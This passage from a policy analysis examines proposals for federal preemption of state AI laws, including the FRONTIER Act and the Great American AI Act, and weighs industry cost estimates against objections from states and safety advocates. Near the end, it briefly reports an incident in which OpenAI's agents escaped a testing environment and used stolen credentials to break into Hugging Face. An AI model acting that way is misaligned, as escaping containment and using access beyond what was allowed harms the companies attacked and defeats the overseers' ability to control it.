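The funding threat could have been the most powerful of these tools. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) put the leftover money at $21 billion, 42 times the amount in Cruz's optional program. NTIA, which runs BEAD, postponed its guidance in March, saying it needed to review comments and hear from state broadband officials. Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*, a blog post published before a comment deadline in late October 2026, still described the use of the money as undecided.

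In April the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, whose AI Act was the only state law the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The order had mainly suggested arguing that state AI laws burden trade between states or that existing federal regulations already override them. In Colorado the Justice Department instead relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the Act made companies prevent unintentional differences in how their AI treated people by race or sex, but exempted some discrimination intended to increase diversity.

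Even if that argument succeeded, it would do little to help a company that dislikes SB 53 or AB 2013, because neither law is about discrimination. Before any court ruled on the merits, Colorado's replacement law removed much of what the department objected to.

The FTC also missed its deadline. On July 1 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement. Under the draft, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), federal law would override a law like Colorado's AI Act "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement records an agency's view of the law, which a court could reject.

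States have not been deterred much. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that they were increasingly regulating AI by June 2026. That spring, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law, SB 5, even though the Computer and Communications Industry Association had asked for a veto.

### The White House framework and the Great American AI Act

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework of recommendations for an AI law, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Roundtable welcomed the framework the same day. It has no legal force, and the White House left Congress to write the bill.

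The most detailed attempt was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4. Unlike the moratorium, it paired preemption with federal duties for developers. Large developers of frontier models would have to publish safety frameworks and hire federally licensed auditors, and every frontier developer would have to report serious safety incidents.

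In return, the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that "development" covers anything a developer does or directs before deployment. States could still regulate how people use AI and apply their general laws to it. The new federal duties on transparency and audits would also expire after three years.

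Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a document from Trahan's office about the bill's effect on state laws. According to the document, the laws the bill would preempt include AB 2013, California's law on training data, and part of a California law on watermarking AI content. The document also said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but did not explain how that differed from preempting them.

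The draft would therefore have overridden both statutes the Roundtable cited in its October 2025 filing. But it would have left in place most of Colorado's rules for businesses that use AI, so a bank that screens applicants with purchased software would have gained very little.

The House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed but thought its preemption clause was so broad that the bill would be harmful overall.

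### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan came back on July 23 with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its duties increase with the developer's size. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
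- Developers with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must also publish a safety framework and pass a yearly independent audit.
- Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending must also keep an outside body continuously checking whether they have reduced catastrophic risks enough.

The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

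The bill would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets, so the word "new" does not seem to protect existing state laws. The bill preserves general laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, laws protecting minors, and states' rules for their own purchases. AB 2013 would probably survive this version, since the training data summaries it requires have little to do with catastrophic risk.

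On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would replace this ceiling with a floor, leaving more protective state laws in place. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast reported that the full text was not yet public. It is unclear whether Obernolte accepts the change. In July, his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presented the bill as a uniform standard that would prevent a patchwork of state laws.

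The four proposals would treat the state laws that most concern the Roundtable quite differently:

| Proposal | California's SB 53 | California's AB 2013 | Colorado's rules on automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Unenforceable for ten years | Unenforceable for ten years | Unenforceable for ten years |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Preempted for three years | Preempted for three years | Mostly survive |
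| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Mostly preempted | Probably survives | Survive |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Survives where it is more protective | Probably survives | Survive |

Deciding which law is "more protective" could be difficult. The July bill would put duties like SB 53's most extensive ones on a startup with $60 million in revenue if it had spent $1 billion on AI. SB 53 would not, because its revenue threshold is $500 million. But a company with $600 million in revenue that spent less on AI could have those duties in California and not under the federal bill. The July bill also has higher fines, up to $1 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. A court could reach different answers depending on whether it compared the laws as a whole or rule by rule.

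A floor would also leave the Roundtable with much of the patchwork of state laws it complains about. The Roundtable had published no statement naming either bill in its title by late August 2026, so its view of them is unknown. Trahan proposed the floor three months after that.

### The next Congress

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

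Democrats won the November midterms and will control both chambers from January (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). That makes a return of the 2025 moratorium unlikely and improves the prospects of a federal floor. But Trump can still veto a bill (Londono 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute), and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats would therefore need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes to pass a floor.

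## How strong are the objections from states and safety advocates?

The objections are strongest against a measure like the 2025 moratorium, which would have removed state protections without replacing them. They are weaker against a federal law with comparable protections, which some safety advocates would accept. The Business Roundtable has said too little about the federal rules it wants to show which kind of measure it supports. Its main argument, that differing state laws are expensive for companies, is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the expense well.

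### What the bill counts show

The Roundtable's evidence for a patchwork is its count of more than 1,100 AI bills introduced in the states by October 2025. The Computer and Communications Industry Association's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) lists 1,134 bills introduced that year and 131 enacted, or about 12 percent. The association lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. The paper's underlying data end in early July, so its count misses later laws such as California's SB 53.

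Texas enacted the most AI laws in CCIA's count, with 12, followed by North Dakota and Utah with 10 each. California, Colorado and New York, the three states the Roundtable named, enacted 11 between them. New York legislators introduced 131 bills and passed five. This suggests that the Roundtable is more concerned about a few demanding laws in influential states than about the total number of state laws.

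Neither count measures how often state laws conflict. Some AI laws apply only to a state's own agencies, and others outlaw particular kinds of deepfake, so they require nothing new of most companies. Laws can also differ without conflicting, since a company can often satisfy several of them by following the strictest. CCIA predicted that each state could pass two or three AI laws a year that each conflict with another state's, but it did not name two existing laws that a company could not obey at the same time.

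Opponents of preemption overstate their case as well. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter to Congress with more than a hundred signatories, advocacy groups and unions wrote that the few regulatory laws states had passed were "intentionally harmonized, not conflicting". But Colorado and California have different rules on hiring software.

### Estimates of the cost

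The U.S. Chamber of Commerce relies heavily on a survey of small businesses, published in its *Empowering Small Business* (2025). In June 2025, Teneo Research questioned 3,870 firms online, all with fewer than 250 employees. Sixty-five percent agreed that they worried about higher compliance and litigation costs from differing state laws on "privacy, AI, and technology", up 14 points in a year. This is decent evidence that owners are worried, but it doesn't show what they spend or how much of the worry is about AI.

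The Chamber has used the same survey answer to support two different policies. In the survey report, it said the worry was about privacy laws and called for a national privacy law. In an article for the Chamber, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) said it was about conflicting AI laws.

Crenshaw and Richards also wrote that new rules from California's privacy regulator would cost small businesses there nearly $16,000 a year, and that a local coffee shop would "think twice" about using AI to expand across state lines. The $16,000 includes the cost of privacy and cybersecurity requirements. Few coffee shops are large enough for the rules to apply.

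The Chamber's most alarming figure is a possible loss of 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030. The Chamber started with a projection by the Common Sense Institute, a think tank, that Colorado's 2024 AI Act would reduce productivity in the state by 1 percent. It then used an economic model to estimate the effects of the same decline nationwide. The estimate assumes that the decline would happen. When the Chamber instead assumed that rules like Colorado's would slow small businesses' AI investment by 0.17 percent, it estimated a loss of 92,000 jobs.

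The Chamber got the larger figure by estimating what would happen if Colorado's requirements applied everywhere. A uniform federal law with those requirements would presumably cost just as much, so even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure the cost of a patchwork of state laws. It is an argument against Colorado's 2024 Act, which the state has since replaced with a narrower law.

CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035 has a similar problem. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue, which CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, calculated in three steps:

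- He took a Penn Wharton estimate that AI will raise US GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year.
- He phased in this gain from 2026, which adds up to about $3.2 trillion over ten years.
- He multiplied the total by 17.3 percent, the average share of GDP that the federal government collects.

Penn Wharton estimated the effect of AI, not of preemption. By crediting preemption with the whole gain, Wagener in effect assumed that AI would add nothing to GDP before 2036 if state laws stayed in place. He argued that state laws would delay most of the benefit beyond the ten-year period, but he gave no evidence for a delay that long. If state laws instead cost the country a tenth of the gain, the same arithmetic would give $56 billion.

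The other $39 billion would come from cheaper federal contracts. Wagener assumed that workers who use AI are 15 percent more productive and that preemption would increase AI adoption among contractors by 20 percent. He multiplied the two to get a 3 percent saving on $1.3 trillion of professional services. This calculation holds only if preemption leads an additional 20 percent of all contract workers to use AI. If half of them already used it and the number of users grew by 20 percent, the saving would be half as large.

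Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had put the total at up to $269 billion. The estimate more than doubled mainly because he used a different forecast of AI's effect on growth and calculated the revenue differently. He had no new evidence about the cost of state laws.

There seems to be no independent national estimate of what differing state AI laws cost companies. A useful estimate would compare the cost of obeying several states' laws with the cost of obeying a single federal law of similar strictness. Differing laws probably do add costs, since a national employer has to pay someone to work out which rules apply where. Whether those costs are large enough to justify overriding the state laws is unknown.

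### Would general laws fill the gap?

State officials of both parties objected that the moratorium would remove protections before Congress had written its own. In June, 17 Republican governors (2025) told congressional leaders that states would have to wait for "as-yet-unwritten" federal regulations. They supported the rest of Trump's budget bill but wanted to keep laws such as Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's requirement to disclose when someone is interacting with AI.

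The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* also quotes objections from 40 attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers and the conservative Heritage Foundation, which complained that there were "no federal safeguards" to replace the state laws. When Republicans considered adding preemption to the defense bill that November, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress against a blanket ban, according to NAAG (2025), their national association. State lawmakers wrote again too, and MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* counts more than 290 signatures, including 103 Republicans, although his party totals add up to 280.

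Supporters of preemption reply that general laws would still protect people. Crenshaw and Richards, for instance, wrote that states should keep enforcing their consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws. The California Attorney General (2025), who opposes preemption, has also pointed out that AI companies must already obey such laws in his state.

The wording of the 2025 proposal partly supports this reply. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) analyzes it for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The proposal would have barred states from imposing "civil liability" or other substantive requirements on AI, except under laws that treated comparable technology the same way. Victims of AI-assisted fraud could therefore probably still have sued under ordinary fraud law. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial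 lawyers, probably exaggerated when it claimed that the proposed moratorium would block even suits for fraud and wrongful death.

General laws would have been a poor substitute for rules that apply before anyone is harmed. Haykel thought the moratorium would likely void Utah's disclosure law, which the governors had praised, and an Illinois law that prohibits discriminatory uses of AI in employment and requires employers to tell workers when they use it. In Illinois, a rejected applicant could still have sued under the state's general civil rights law, but without the notice, the applicant might never have learned that AI was involved.

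Some general privacy laws were at risk too. Texas lets people opt out of automated profiling that a company uses to make important decisions about them. Haykel thought a court might treat the opt-out as regulation of automated decisions and void it. State laws on government agencies' use of AI were mostly safer because they do not clearly regulate interstate commerce.

The Business Roundtable also argues that existing laws can handle many uses of AI. Yet in the same October 2025 filing, it asked the Federal Trade Commission to modify or set aside a ruling against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. The Commission had applied a general rule against unfair business practices. The Roundtable objected that the ruling could make companies liable for fraud they neither intended nor knew about. This concern is reasonable, but if general laws are to take the place of AI-specific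 ones, narrowing the general laws too would leave people with less protection.

### States as testing grounds

Opponents of preemption also argue that states can act faster than Congress and learn from one another's mistakes. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) proposes federal baselines that leave states room to experiment. The California attorney general has argued that state laws often become models for federal ones, and that California regulates technology and is still home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies. Their presence shows that regulation has not driven them out, but it is weak evidence about the effects of newer laws such as SB 53, which had not yet taken effect when he wrote.

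Colorado's experience partly supports the case for letting states experiment. The state found serious problems with its 2024 Act and replaced it before any company had to comply. Crenshaw and Richards reported, as good news for business, that New Mexico and Virginia had considered similar bills and rejected them, but supporters of state experiments would also welcome that result. But because the Act never took effect, nobody learned whether it would have reduced discrimination.

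Thierer (2025), of the free-market R Street Institute, told a House subcommittee that state experiments stop working when one or two large states effectively set the rules for everyone. If a developer follows California's rules nationwide, people in Texas live with the choices of legislators they cannot vote out, and Texas cannot find out what happens under lighter rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and its allies made the same point in their June letter supporting the moratorium.

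Thierer noted that some Democratic governors also worried about a patchwork of state laws. Jared Polis of Colorado even supported a moratorium. Ned Lamont of Connecticut said he worried about "every state going out and doing their own thing", though he later signed his state's broad AI law.

Thierer's argument is most convincing for laws about how companies build AI models. A developer normally trains a model once and sells access to it across the country, so one state's training requirements would affect everyone. The argument is less convincing for the rules that affect most Roundtable members. An employer can limit Colorado's notices to applicants in Colorado, though it may choose to send them everywhere because that is simpler.

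The complaint about California is also hard to reconcile with the complaint about a patchwork. If every company follows the strictest state's rules, companies have something close to a single national standard, and their real objection is that it is too strict. They face a patchwork only when no single procedure satisfies every state's requirements.

Congress has overridden state laws in other industries, and Thierer cited airlines, railroads and medical devices as precedents. The medical device law stops states from adding to or departing from federal requirements for a device. It is therefore a precedent for preemption by a federal law that sets its own requirements, which the moratorium did not do. The airline law is closer to the moratorium because it stops states from regulating fares and routes that Congress wanted to leave to competition, but federal safety rules for aircraft remained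 in force.

### Severe risks from frontier models

Safety advocates worried that the moratorium would prevent states from regulating the most powerful models for ten years while Congress did nothing. Haykel warned that it would block laws like New York's RAISE Act, then a bill. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in a *New York Times* essay in June 2025 that a ten-year ban was too blunt for a technology changing so quickly. He wanted Congress to make frontier developers publish how they test for and limit serious risks.

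Neither Amodei nor Haykel rejected preemption altogether. Amodei accepted that a federal transparency standard could replace state laws. Haykel wrote that preemption was "not necessarily harmful" and could spare small companies high compliance costs, but he wanted any federal framework to protect the public about as well as the state laws it displaced.

Thierer replied that frontier models are exactly where Congress should override the states. He argued that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence available to federal officials, so the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation should oversee these models. This is a good argument for having federal experts judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but a weaker one against SB 53, because a state does not need classified intelligence to require a company to publish its safety framework or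 report an accident.

Events in 2026 strengthened the case for federal rules, as state officials acknowledged. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) describes a September letter from a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general. They cited a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a widely used library of AI models. They asked Congress for expert federal oversight of safety testing and a uniform government response to incidents, but they also wanted states to still be able to oversee the industry.

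The incident also makes one of the Roundtable's arguments harder to use against frontier safety laws. In March 2025, the group said AI regulation should address real-world threats rather than "conjectural harm". An AI system escaping its test environment and breaking into another company's computers is no longer conjectural, although the worst outcomes that SB 53 addresses still are.

Congress could try to satisfy both sides by preempting only state rules on how companies develop AI, leaving states to regulate its use. Thierer supports roughly this division, and the Great American AI Act draft adopted it. Demand Progress and its allies replied that the division would fail in practice. They argued that if a state forbids a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon, the developer has to train the model to refuse, and could then claim that the state was regulating development. Even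 if such claims failed in court, the cost of fighting them might discourage attorneys general from enforcing state laws.

This is a serious problem for laws about what a model may produce. Filters added after training could satisfy some of these laws, but the letter points out that developers treat filters as a last line of defense. The problem is much smaller for laws about how businesses use AI. A bank can explain why it refused a loan, or have an employee review the decision, without changing how the model was trained.

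### Which objections apply to the Roundtable's proposal

Some opponents reject any preemption, some reject only federal rules that bar states from setting stricter ones, and others object to removing state laws without replacing them. The Roundtable's position has shifted, so the last objection applies more to some versions of it than to others.

| Objection | Who has made it | Does it apply to the Roundtable? |
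|---|---|---|
| Congress should not preempt state AI laws at all | State and local government groups | Yes |
| Federal law should be a floor, not a ceiling | California's attorney general, Demand Progress and its allies | Yes, if "broad" preemption means a ceiling, as it seems to |
| Congress should not remove state protections without replacing them | Republican governors, Haykel | Partly, depending on the federal rules the Roundtable would accept |

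The groups in the first row include NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers. In a joint letter on the moratorium, they asked Congress to oppose "any future attempts to preempt" states' power to regulate AI. This objection applies most directly to the Roundtable's position, but it is also the hardest to defend because it would rule out even a federal law that protected people better than every state law it replaced.

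The case for a federal minimum standard is stronger, because people would keep any better protection their state already gave them. But companies would still face much of the current patchwork of state laws, so whether states can exceed the federal standard is probably the real disagreement between the two sides. The evidence on compliance costs is too poor to settle it.

The third objection applies more to some Roundtable documents than to others. In March 2025, the group requested a law that combined preemption with consumer protections, which would address much of what the governors and Haykel said. By October it preferred "targeted guardrails", which might provide a substitute for a state law on deepfakes but none for Colorado's right to an explanation. In March 2026, it went no further on protections for the public than calling for AI legislation that "strengthens public trust".
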